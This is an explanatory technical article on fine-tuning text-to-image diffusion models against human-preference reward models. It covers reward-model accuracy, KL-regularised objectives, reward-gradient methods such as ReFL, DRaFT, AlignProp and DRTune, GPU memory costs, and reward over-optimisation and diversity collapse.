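# Fine-tuning text-to-image diffusion models on human-preference rewards: gains, lost diversity and GPU memory

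## How an image generator is trained against a model of human preference

A text-to-image model turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images. The resulting base model imitates that collection, but it often miscounts objects, mixes up colours or draws distorted hands. Since about 2023, many developers have added a second stage. People compare pairs of generated images and mark the one they prefer. A separate network, called the reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each image a single score. The developers then adjust the generator so that its images score higher. The procedure comes from language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

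Raising the preference score is relatively easy, but the methods differ in how much of the base model's variety they preserve and how much GPU memory and computing time they need.

### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. During training, a program takes an image x₀ and mixes it with Gaussian noise ε,

x_t = a_t x₀ + b_t ε,

where t says how far the corruption has gone. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the caption c, and has to predict the noise; the loss is the squared error of that prediction. At the last level, T, almost nothing of the image is left. A network that can remove a little noise at every level can therefore start from pure noise and work its way back to a picture.

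To generate, the sampler draws x_T from a standard normal distribution and then, for t = T down to 1, draws

x_{t−1} ~ Normal(μ_θ(x_t, t, c), s_t² I).

The mean μ_θ follows from the network's noise prediction, and a preset schedule determines s_t. Training uses about a thousand noise levels, but samplers skip most of them, so in practice T is between 20 and 50. The whole sequence from x_T to x₀ is the trajectory. Each step is a Gaussian draw with a computable probability, and multiplying these T probabilities gives the probability of the trajectory. The probability of the finished image is intractable because it requires summing over every trajectory that could have produced it. Much of the work in reward fine-tuning goes into avoiding this calculation.

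Stable Diffusion denoises images in a compressed space, a design that goes back to *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). An autoencoder shrinks a 512 × 512 colour image to a 64 × 64 grid with four channels, which holds 48 times fewer numbers. All T denoising steps work on that grid, and a decoder then turns the final grid into pixels in a single pass. Reward models take pixels as input, so the decoder must run before an image can be scored.

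Samplers nearly always add classifier-free guidance. At each step the network runs twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅) + w · [ε_θ(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)].

The number w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the prompted prediction is used unchanged. Larger values make images follow the prompt more closely but also make the images for one prompt more alike. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, found that users of their image-generation site usually chose pictures made at a scale of 9 over pictures made at 3, even though high scales worsen the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. Raising w can therefore probably increase a preference score and reduce variety without any training, so a fair comparison between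 a base model and its tuned version must use the same w for both.

The Stable Diffusion 3 family, which Stability AI introduced in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), works a little differently, as do the FLUX models of Black Forest Labs. These are rectified flows. Their mixtures lie on a straight line between image and noise, which *ConceptAttention* (2025) writes as

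z_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε, with t running from 0 to 1.

The direction along that line, ε − x₀, is constant, and the network in effect learns to predict it from z_t. To generate an image, the sampler starts with noise at t = 1 and takes T small steps against the predicted direction, which amounts to solving an ordinary differential equation. The sampler's path still bends somewhat, because many image–noise lines cross at any one point and the network can only output their average direction. The sampler adds no further noise, so the starting noise and the prompt completely determine the image.

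This determinism is a problem for reward training methods that raise or lower the probability of each sampling step, because a step without a random draw has no such probability to adjust. These methods must first add noise back. Flow-GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method from 2025, does this by replacing the ordinary differential equation with a stochastic one.

### A score learned from comparisons

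People who mark pictures out of ten use the scale inconsistently, so most projects collect comparisons. The usual statistical model for them is that of Bradley and Terry, from 1952. It gives every image a hidden score r(x, c) for the prompt c and sets

P(A preferred to B | c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A, c) − r(B, c)])).

Two images with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring image a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The reward model is a network that outputs r and is trained to minimise −log P over the recorded choices. Because the formula uses only the gap between scores, the scores have no natural zero, and an ImageReward score of 0.3 can't be compared with a PickScore of 0.3.

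Three reward models from 2023 appear in most experiments on this subject. The earliest is *ImageReward*. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to rank four to nine images per prompt, which yielded 136,892 compared pairs over 8,878 prompts. They fitted a scorer on top of BLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. The scorer picks the preferred image in 65.1% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for chance and 65.3% for the annotators' agreement with one another.

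Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on choices from their site, where people typed their own prompts and chose between two images. The training set holds 583,747 examples from 4,375 users. The scorer is a fine-tuned CLIP, a pair of encoders that turn an image and a text into vectors whose inner product measures how well the two match. Fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight A100 GPUs. On a test that gives half marks for ties, PickScore reached 70.5%, against 56.8% for guessing and 68.0% for human judges. Those judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the prompt's writer had in mind, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the paper's word "superhuman" suggests.

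Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, collected 798,090 human choices between images and fine-tuned CLIP on them to produce HPSv2. It scores 83.3% on its own test set, but most of the increase over earlier scores comes from easier image pairs. The test set includes comparisons between generators of very different strength. Annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the older GLIDE, but only 65% of the time when comparing it with Stable Diffusion 1.4. On ImageReward's test pairs, HPSv2 scores 65.7%, barely higher than ImageReward.

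Since 2025 developers have mostly built reward models on vision-language models, which are large language models that also take images as input. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL on 1.17 million comparisons, with 9 to 19 annotators on each pair outside the Midjourney portion. Their loss treats each score as a normal distribution with its own width, so that uncertain pairs have less influence on training. Most of the improvement came from the larger network. A CLIP model trained under the same conditions agreed with people on 63.5% of pairs in the new test set, compared with 76.3% for Qwen2-VL with the ordinary loss, and the new loss added 0.6 points. The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs on which each model agrees with people. The last row comes from *HPSv3++* (2026) and the rest from *HPSv3*.

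| Reward model | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPDv2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward (2023) | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore (2023) | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 (2025) | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| HPSv3++ (2026) | 66.0 | 70.5 | – | 86.7 |

Scores in the first column have barely changed in three years, presumably because annotator disagreement limits how high they can go. The 2023 models fall behind in the last column, which includes image pairs from recent generators such as FLUX.1-dev.

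A reward model can agree with human voters and still be poor at recognizing what is in a picture. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the true caption over a false one for the same image. On WhatsUp, which tests spatial relations such as "left of" and "above", ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored between 50% and 52%, about chance. HPSv3 scored 85.9%, but the untuned vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL scored 97.0%, and Su and colleagues conclude that preference training eroded an ability the model already had. They take Qwen2.5-VL to be HPSv3's starting point, whereas Ma and colleagues name its predecessor, Qwen2-VL, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. In support of their conclusion, a smaller Qwen model that Su and colleagues trained on preference pairs also became less accurate.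 Adding pairs with the same image but different captions largely reversed the decline.

Some researchers blame the image encoder. *DRM* (2026) argues that CLIP-style encoders, which most vision-language models also use, keep an image's meaning but lose its structure and detail. *DRM* and *DiT-Reward* (2026) instead build the scorer from an image generator's internal features.

### When the score misleads

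In reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, the reward score keeps rising while the quality people see stalls or falls. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the reward model, which imperfectly approximates human judgement and has quirks that a generator will exploit if it is optimised strongly enough.

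A larger reward model does not remove the problem. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) fitted a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model to about 5 million votes from the Arena leaderboard, a public site where visitors compare anonymous models. They then trained FLUX.2-dev, a 32-billion-parameter generator, to raise only the score from this reward model. The score rose throughout training, but image quality soon levelled off and then declined. Even the best of five saved checkpoints won only 50.7% of comparisons with the base model when Gemini 3.5 Flash judged and 41.7% when GPT-5.4 did. Training on PickScore alone gave win rates of 46.1% and 51.7%, respectively. On Ideogram 4, a stronger base model by its Arena rating, training on only the Arena score and a text-legibility reward cut the win rate to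 26.6%.

An audit of 205 failures from a later run, which already included some of the safeguards below, found two recurring problems. The model added unrequested, garbled lettering, and it produced photorealistic images when the prompt specified a drawing style. Su and colleagues also saw the second problem, with a different reward model and different generators. After training on HPSv3, one of their generators produced a photorealistic portrait on black when prompted for a flat vector logo on a white background.

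The same optimiser did well with a better reward. Ban and colleagues added a checklist of questions about whether the image contains what the prompt asked for, a penalty for unrequested additions, and detectors that cancel the preference reward when they find a known exploit. They then averaged the weights of two runs, one trained with the detectors and one without. The resulting FLUX.2-dev won 66.0% of comparisons judged by Gemini and gained 69 rating points in blind human votes on Arena, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct contests with the base model. Training the reward model on more votes also helped, with diminishing returns. The win rate was 53.7% with 10,000 pairs, 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full 5.6 million. All these results come from one random seed per setting.

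Older reward models also work poorly when the generator is better than the images they learned from. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues explain this through CLIP's similarity measure, which rises with the information that image and text share and falls as the image's total information grows. For a weak generator, better images mostly share more information with the prompt, so the score rises with quality. A strong generator already covers the prompt, so extra texture or background detail only adds to the image's total information and lowers the score. When they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo on raw CLIP similarity, the run crashed and an automatic aesthetic score dropped from 6.29 to 5.18. With ImageReward the pictures hardly changed, and with PickScore they gained detail but lost fidelity in style and colour.

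The case is weaker for reward models trained on human votes. Ba and colleagues also tested scorers on pairs of images where the one made from a richer, rewritten prompt counted as better by construction. ImageReward scored that image higher in 58% of pairs, HPSv2 in 72% and PickScore in 75%. PickScore therefore has the flaw only to a degree, since it usually favours the more detailed image.

A reward model can also become less useful within a single training run. According to *HPSv3++*, images for the same prompt grow more alike as reinforcement learning proceeds, and the spread of HPSv3's scores among them shrank from 1.07 to 0.82, which leaves less signal to learn from. HPSv3++ takes the training step as an input, and the spread of its scores grew from 1.23 to 2.67 over the run. Its loss function directly encourages spread, so this increase is weak evidence that it is a better reward model.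 A small human study provides better evidence. On 100 prompts, 12 annotators preferred the Qwen-Image generator trained with HPSv3++ to the one trained with HPSv3 in 77.5% of comparisons.

### Reward against distance from the base model

Since the score is only reliable near the kind of images the reward model has seen, most methods try to raise it without moving the generator far. The standard objective for a generator with distribution p is

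J(p) = E_p[r(x, c)] − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ p_base).

KL(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log p(x) − log q(x) over images drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. The reward weight β sets the exchange rate: a large β favours reward, a small one closeness to the base model. (Many papers write β for the coefficient of the penalty, the inverse of the β used here.)

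This objective has an exact solution. Define the reward-tilted distribution

p*(x | c) = p_base(x | c) · exp(β r(x, c)) / Z(c),

where Z(c), the average of exp(βr) under the base model, makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives βr = log p* − log p_base + log Z. Put that into the objective and p_base cancels:

β J(p) = E_p[βr − log p + log p_base] = log Z − KL(p ‖ p*).

Z does not depend on p, and the divergence is never negative, so J is largest exactly when p = p*.

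Under this formula, two images with equal scores keep the same relative odds that they had under the base model, so the optimal generator need not produce near copies as long as β is moderate. Without any penalty, β is infinite and the optimal generator produces its top-scoring image every time. Any loss of diversity beyond what the tilt implies therefore comes from the training method or a missing penalty, rather than from the objective itself.

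An example shows the exchange rate. Suppose that the base model's scores on some prompt follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance σ². Multiplying that density by exp(βr) and completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same variance and mean m + βσ². Here log Z = βm + β²σ²/2, and the divergence from the base model is

KL(p* ‖ p_base) = β(m + βσ²) − log Z = β²σ²/2.

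With σ = 0.5 and β = 4, the mean score rises by 1.0, or two standard deviations, and the KL divergence from the base model is 2 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). An image with the new mean score would have been at the threshold of the top 2.3% of the base model's output. Doubling the gain quadruples the divergence. At the same β, a prompt with half the spread in scores gains only a quarter as much, so prompts whose images all score alike hardly improve. The upper tail of real scores eventually becomes thinner than that of a normal curve, and from there the gains run out sooner.

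The divergence between image distributions cannot be computed during training because, as explained earlier, the probability of a finished image cannot be computed. The divergence between trajectories can be, since it is a sum of simple Gaussian terms over the T steps. It is never smaller than the divergence between images, so *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, by Wallace, Dang and colleagues, uses it as an upper bound, as do other papers.

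Diffusion-DPO does not use a separate reward model. Solving the tilted-distribution formula for r expresses the reward in terms of the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's. When this expression is substituted into the Bradley–Terry formula, Z cancels. The resulting loss, computed on recorded pairs, trains the generator to improve on the base model's denoising more for the preferred image than for the rejected one. Stable Diffusion XL tuned on 851,293 Pick-a-Pic pairs won 70% of human comparisons with its base model on one standard prompt set.

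Many fine-tuning runs freeze the generator's own weights and use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA adds a trainable product BA to a d × d weight matrix W, where B has only k columns and A only k rows. For d = 4,000 and k = 32, this means training 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million. The optimiser stores far less, and switching the addition off restores the base model, which is useful when the loss also requires p_base. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev this way. LoRA does much less to reduce activation memory, which is the bottleneck when the reward gradient runs back through the sampler.

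### Measuring variety

To measure diversity, researchers generate n images for each prompt, compute the distance between every two images, and average over the n(n − 1)/2 pairs and then over prompts. The distance metric determines which differences between images are measured.

CLIP distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two images' CLIP vectors. It captures differences in subject, setting and style, but is poor at capturing layout and fine detail. CLIP scored 48.9% in Su and colleagues' caption test on object positions, so pictures that differ mainly in who stands where may have small CLIP distances between them.

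Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) errs in the opposite direction. It compares two images' feature maps from a pretrained network position by position, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Moving the same cat a fifth of the way across the frame changes the features at nearly every position, so LPIPS can indicate healthy variety in a set of images that all show one cat in one pose.

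DreamSim falls between the two. It combines several pretrained encoders, including CLIP, and tunes them on human judgments of which of two images looks more like a third. As a result, it responds to pose, colour and composition as well as content, but only weakly to small local differences such as lettering or skin texture.

These distances don't measure image quality, so a generator that starts to produce varied but bad images will score as more diverse. The average distance also hides how the images are grouped. If ten images form two groups of five exact copies, with a distance of 1 between the groups, their average distance is 25/45, or about 0.56. Ten images that all differ from one another by 0.56 have the same average, but anyone looking at the two sets would say that only the first had collapsed.

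## Sending the reward gradient back through the sampler

ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are neural networks, so software can compute how changing any pixel of an image would change their scores. The decoder that turns the latent grid into pixels and the denoiser that the sampler applies T times are also networks, so the chain rule can carry these derivatives back to the generator's weights θ. The most direct way to raise the score is therefore to generate an image, score it, compute the derivatives with respect to θ, and move the weights in the direction that increases the score. The reward gradient gives a direction for every pixel, whereas a policy gradient uses only one number per image.

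The algebra is simplest for a deterministic sampler such as DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), where the starting noise x_T is the only random draw. Each step has the form

x_{t−1} = u_t x_t + v_t ε_θ(x_t, t, c),

where the noise schedule sets the numbers u_t and v_t. A small change in x_t affects x_{t−1} both directly and through the network's prediction:

A_t = ∂x_{t−1}/∂x_t = u_t I + v_t J_t.

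Here J_t is the matrix of derivatives of the network's output with respect to its input. The same weights act at every step, so the gradient is a sum over steps:

∇_θ r = Σ_t (∂r/∂x₀) · A₁A₂⋯A_{t−1} · v_t · ∂ε_θ(x_t, t, c)/∂θ, with t from 1 to T.

The term for the final denoising step, t = 1, contains no A matrices, while the term for the noisiest step contains T − 1 of them. If the matrices tend to stretch what they multiply, their product grows exponentially. Computing the product also requires intermediate results from every network call along the way. The methods below differ mainly in which terms of the sum they keep.

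### One late step

Xu and colleagues published such a method, ReFL (reward feedback learning), together with ImageReward. ReFL keeps one term. It relies on the fact that the network's noise prediction at any step also gives a guess at the finished picture,

x̂₀ = (x_t − b_t ε_θ(x_t, t, c)) / a_t.

In a 40-step sampler, predictions of the final image, x̂₀, all scored poorly for the first 15 steps. After step 30, ImageReward's scores mostly distinguished the images that would turn out well. ReFL therefore runs the sampler without tracking gradients until a random point in the last ten steps. It then calls the network once with gradients on, predicts x̂₀ directly, decodes and scores it, and backpropagates through that single call. ReFL uses half of each batch of 128 for the ordinary denoising loss on captioned images, which loosely ties the model to its pretraining.

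Annotators preferred the tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to its base model in 58.8% of comparisons on 466 real user prompts. The best alternative method, fine-tuning on reward-filtered data, won 55.2%. Xu and colleagues chose the denoising step at random because training only on the last step was unstable and gave bad results. Later work trained successfully on the last step using LoRA and gradient clipping, so the instability probably came from the training set-up.

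### Where the memory goes

Stable Diffusion's denoiser has about 800 million weights, which take 3.2 GB at four bytes each. Ordinary training also stores a gradient and two running averages for the Adam optimiser for each weight, which take another 9.6 GB. The weights of the frozen decoder and reward model also take memory. None of this memory use depends on the number of sampling steps.

Activation memory does. For a layer h = Wx, the gradient with respect to W is the incoming gradient multiplied by xᵀ, so x must stay in memory until the backward pass reaches that layer. The denoiser runs on a different input at each step, and a naive implementation keeps all T sets:

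memory ≈ weights and optimiser state + T × (activations of one step) + decoder activations + reward-model activations.

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimated that backpropagating through 50 chained steps of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would take about 1 TB of memory, because normal training on one image at a time takes about 20 GB. That estimate is too high, since the memory for weights and optimiser state doesn't grow with the number of steps. If those account for 13 of the 20 GB, as they would at full precision, 50 steps need about 350 GB of activations, which is still far more than the 40 or 80 GB on an A100 GPU.

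LoRA cuts the number of trained weights from 800 million to 800,000, which removes nearly all the gradient and optimiser storage. Prabhudesai and colleagues say it halves the total memory to about 500 GB, but this figure depends on the same multiplication. LoRA's small matrices still need their layer inputs for the backward pass, so most of the activations stay in memory.

Gradient checkpointing saves far more memory. During sampling, the program stores only each step's input, x_t, and discards the network's activations. In the backward pass, starting from the finished image, it reruns the network on x₁ to recover that step's activations, uses them, deletes them and moves on to x₂. Only one step's activations are in memory at a time. Each stored input is a latent grid of about 65 kilobytes, so 50 of them take about 3 megabytes. With checkpointing and LoRA, full backpropagation fitted into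 15 GB, the only one of the three totals that Prabhudesai and colleagues could have measured on a single GPU.

Checkpointing makes each update slower, because every differentiated step needs a second forward pass. Truncation saves time and memory by differentiating only the last K of the T sampling steps. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of compute and a backward pass about 2, an update with checkpointing takes roughly T + 3K units. For T = 50, this is 53 units at K = 1 and 200 at K = 50. When K is small, most of the compute goes to generating the image.

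The remaining terms take more memory with larger models. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) fine-tuned Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, using the 7-billion-parameter vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL as its reward model. The clips had 49 frames at 512 × 288 pixels, the sampler took 25 steps, and each 80 GB A100 handled one clip at a time with checkpointing on. The score is the overall result on VBench-2.0, a set of automatic video tests. The base model scored 53.0.

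| Steps differentiated (K) | Peak memory per GPU | VBench-2.0 score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 GB | 53.2 |
| 2 | 63 GB | 54.4 |
| 3 | 69 GB | 55.1 |
| 4 | 75 GB | 55.4 |

Each extra step added 6 or 7 GB, so all 25 steps would need about 210 GB if memory kept growing linearly. This growth is puzzling because the paper's checkpointing scheme stores only the latent input of each step, which is about a megabyte for such a clip. The implementation must also be keeping other tensors in memory. Increasing K from 3 to 4 improved the score by little more than the variation between random seeds.

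The decoder and the reward model affected memory use as much as the sampler did. At K = 2, replacing the lightweight decoder with Wan2.1's original one raised the peak from 63 to 81 GB, as much as three extra denoising steps, for a statistically negligible gain in score. Giving the reward model 10 frames instead of 2 raised memory from 62 to 75 GB, but this was worthwhile because the score rose from 50.8 to 55.4. In the same study, Flow-GRPO, which does not differentiate the reward, saved only 7 GB on this model. It needed 68 GB, and its updates took 75 seconds, compared with 24 for updates that used the reward gradient.

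### From the whole chain to a few steps

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, made full backpropagation practical for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their method, DRaFT, differentiates through all 50 sampling steps, using LoRA and gradient checkpointing. The variant DRaFT-K treats x_K as a constant, so only the gradient terms for t = 1 to K remain. Clark and colleagues trained each version for 10,000 updates with HPSv2 as the reward, and measured HPSv2 scores on the HPSv2 benchmark prompts.

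| Method | HPSv2 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.270 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT-10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.347 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |

Differentiating through more steps slowed training and gave worse results. The worse results were likely caused by the product of A matrices. Gradient norms exploded as K increased, and beyond K = 30 the gradient was almost unrelated in direction to DRaFT-1's. Very tight gradient clipping helped the 50-step version considerably, but it still did worse. DRaFT-1 trained almost equally well at every clipping level.

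DRaFT-LV, the low-variance version, uses each generated image to compute more than one reward gradient. After sampling, it adds a little fresh noise to the finished image, returning it to the last noise level, and removes that noise with one network call. It does this twice with different noise and adds up the reward gradients. Generating the image already takes 50 network calls, so the extra passes add only about 10% to the computation. Training needs about half as many updates as with DRaFT-1. The HPSv2 runs took around 8 hours on 16 Google TPUv4 chips.

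Sending the reward gradient back through the sampler was much faster than early policy gradient methods. On the LAION aesthetic predictor, which rates images from 1 to 10 without using the prompt, Clark and colleagues found their approach more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a policy gradient method from the same year. Prabhudesai and colleagues reported a smaller gap for their method, AlignProp. On four A100s, it reached an HPSv2 score of 0.28 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours.

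AlignProp backpropagates through a random number of sampling steps, drawn uniformly between 0 and 50 for each update. On held-out prompts, the HPSv2 score rose from 0.286 to 0.332. Crowd workers preferred AlignProp's images to the base model's for quality in 79% of 500 responses and for fidelity to the prompt in 66%. In the comparison with ReFL's images, the figures were 71% and 65%.

DRaFT and AlignProp report different best values of K. After 100 epochs, AlignProp reached 0.330 with random K, 0.314 with K fixed at 10 and 0.291 with K fixed at 1. Clark and colleagues found the opposite ordering after a fixed number of updates, so the lower compute of short truncation can't explain their result. AlignProp's K = 1 run may have needed more training. In *Diffusion-DRF*, scores rose with K up to K = 4, which fits DRaFT's finding that five steps do slightly better than one.

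### Near-identical images

DRaFT and AlignProp maximise the average reward with no KL penalty, so nothing in their objective stops the generator from producing its highest-scoring image every time. ReFL's denoising loss counteracts this only indirectly. Adjoint Matching, a later method, restores the KL penalty while still using the reward gradient.

The early papers documented the result mostly with pictures. When Clark and colleagues trained on the aesthetic predictor, images first improved and then became nearly identical. With full backpropagation, AlignProp collapsed within two epochs to producing the same image for every prompt, which is the optimum for a reward that ignores the prompt. Prabhudesai and colleagues randomised K to prevent this collapse.

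*Diffusion-DRF* measures the change in diversity for video, using VBench-2.0's diversity score instead of CLIP or DreamSim distance. Training on PickScore cut diversity from 58.6 to 29.5 and the overall score from 53.0 to 49.6. Training on VideoAlign, a reward model trained on human preferences for videos, reduced diversity to 52.4. Diffusion-DRF's own reward, which is based on a general-purpose vision-language model's answers to many specific questions about the clip, often with a real video for comparison, raised it to 64.4. All three runs backpropagate through the end of the sampler, so the choice of reward clearly matters. Training with Diffusion-DRF still collapsed after about 3,000 updates, and its best checkpoint came at 1,500.

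Part of the gain in score is specific to the reward model. DRaFT-1 raised the HPSv2 score by 0.077 when trained on HPSv2 but by only 0.018 when trained on PickScore. The two reward models have somewhat different preferences, so over-optimisation does not explain all of the difference. Tuned models also added detail when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

Clark and colleagues tried several remedies for collapse. Randomly disabling 95% of the aesthetic predictor's units did not prevent it. Rewarding LPIPS distance between images in a batch increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and produced overly stylised pictures. The most useful fix was to multiply the LoRA weights by a constant below 1 after training, which moves the generator partway back to the base model. When they trained the generator to raise its HPSv2 score, this scaling preserved PickScore better than stopping early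 or adding a KL penalty. The comparison put the KL penalty at a disadvantage, however, because they computed it only at the last denoising step. ImageReFL later used a related method, combining the original and tuned models during sampling.

### Texture before layout

Truncation also biases the gradient. DRaFT-K leaves out the same terms at every update, so the resulting error does not average out as sampling noise does. By the last few steps, x_t already fixes where the objects are and how large they are. Changing the network's prediction at those steps can sharpen an edge or add detail to a surface, but it can hardly move a person from left to right. The retained terms therefore train the model mainly to improve texture and provide almost no signal for improving layout.

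Prabhudesai and colleagues switched AlignProp's LoRA weights off for ten sampling steps at a time and found that the early steps mainly controlled content, while the late steps controlled fine detail. Truncated training still affects content because all steps share the same weights. Clark and colleagues had to apply DRaFT-1's LoRA weights for at least 10 to 20 steps before images changed much, although training had backpropagated through only the last step. The changes at earlier steps are a side effect, though, and training doesn't directly optimise them because it computes no gradient through those steps.

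Choosing K at random does not remove the bias. With K uniform on the whole numbers from 0 to 50, the final denoising step contributes to 98% of updates and the noisiest step to 2%. Dividing each term by its probability of inclusion would correct this, but AlignProp does not do so. The correction would also multiply the terms from early denoising steps by up to 51, and those terms are already the most likely to explode.

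DRTune (deep reward tuning) reaches the early steps by a different route. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reward Supervisions for Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, treat the input of each network call as a constant when they differentiate:

x_{t−1} = u_t x_t + v_t ε_θ(stop(x_t), t, c).

The Jacobian J_t then disappears and A_t becomes the single number u_t. Computing a step's contribution to the gradient no longer requires backpropagation through the later network calls, so DRTune can skip backpropagation for most steps. It trains K equally spaced steps from a random starting point and, like ReFL, sometimes ends sampling early and scores the predicted image x̂₀. Training about one step in ten, or 5 out of 50, worked best.

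With the deterministic sampler, the remaining factors simplify. Since u_t = a_{t−1}/a_t, the number multiplying step t's network derivative is

u₁u₂⋯u_{t−1} · v_t = b_{t−1}/a_{t−1} − b_t/a_t.

DRTune weights each step's gradient by how much the noise-to-signal ratio falls during that step. With Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, the ratio falls most in the early, noisy steps, so they receive substantial weight without an exploding product of derivatives. DRTune's gradient is biased too, because it ignores how a change at one step alters the network's later predictions.

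Wu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method for two hours on four A100s. Besides preference scores, they used a reward for left–right symmetry, which depends on the layout of the whole picture. HPSv2.1 is a later version of HPSv2, and its scores are multiplied by 100 here. For each column, they trained separately on that column's reward.

| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Symmetry error (lower is better) |
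|---|---|---|---|
| ReFL, stopping in the last 20 steps | 39.4 | 0.2491 | 0.73 |
| DRaFT-LV | 39.0 | 0.2477 | 0.76 |
| DRaFT-10 | 37.6 | 0.2456 | 0.73 |
| AlignProp | 34.0 | 0.2297 | 0.78 |
| DRTune | 40.6 | 0.2492 | 0.06 |

Only DRTune learned symmetry. Its lead over ReFL on the preference scores was small, and on PickScore it was almost zero. A generator can apparently raise these scores a lot through colour and detail alone, which would explain why last-step training looks so effective when measured by HPSv2. AlignProp's poor results also support short truncation over random truncation at equal compute. Adding the stop-gradient to AlignProp roughly halved the number of iterations it needed, so exploding gradients partly explain its weakness.

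Wu and colleagues then tuned Stable Diffusion XL on HPSv2.1, training 3 of the 25 sampling steps on eight 80 GB A100s. People preferred the result to the base model in 69% of comparisons on 400 prompts, and its advantage was smallest on photographs. They preferred it to Midjourney 5.2, a commercial generator, in 37% of comparisons. Although the gradient reached early sampling steps more easily with this method, Wu and colleagues still stopped training early to avoid reward hacking and scaled the LoRA weights to 0.7.

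Direct-Align, from *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025), avoids the long chain. It starts from an image and adds noise ε. Because ε is recorded, the equation x₀ = (x_t − b_t ε)/a_t recovers the image from any noise level. ReFL has to rely on the network's prediction, which is poor at early steps. Direct-Align relies mainly on the recorded noise and uses the network's prediction for a smaller part of the reconstruction. It recovers the coarse structure when only 5% of the denoising steps are complete, and at 25% the result is almost indistinguishable from the original. The reward model can therefore score recognisable pictures even while training concentrates on layout. Giving late steps less weight reduces the tendency to optimise texture.

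The same paper pairs Direct-Align with SRPO, which changes the reward instead of the sampler. SRPO uses control words to steer the reward gradient towards the wanted quality, and it penalises unrelated directions.

### Smoothing the reward

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a 2026 conference paper, compare reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image sharply alter a network's output. A reward gradient is good at finding such changes. Kim and Sim therefore replace the score with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood of the image:

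r̃(x, c) = min r(x + δ, c), over all δ with ‖δ‖ < ρ.

Taking this minimum removes sharp spikes in the score but keeps broad plateaus. Solving the minimisation exactly would be slow, so the method, RSA-FT, takes one step of length ρ against the reward gradient and scores the resulting image. It also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, generates the image again and computes the update at the shifted weights. The reward model needs no retraining, but each update requires a second round of generation and backpropagation, which roughly doubles the computation.

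In a DRaFT run on HPSv2, a sharper reward surface correlated with lower scores from other reward models (−0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward). These correlations come from a single type of run followed over time, and anything else that drifted during training would correlate as well. The fine-tuning results in the next table are better evidence. They show Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on HPSv2, with scores on the HPSv2 benchmark before and after adding RSA-FT. PickScore, multiplied by 100 in the table, was not used in training.

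| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23.6 | 20.6 |
| DRaFT-LV | 26.9 → 28.3 | 20.7 → 20.9 |
| AlignProp | 24.9 → 32.0 | 20.2 → 21.5 |
| ReFL | 35.0 → 35.8 | 22.0 → 22.1 |
| DRTune | 34.9 → 35.6 | 21.9 → 21.9 |

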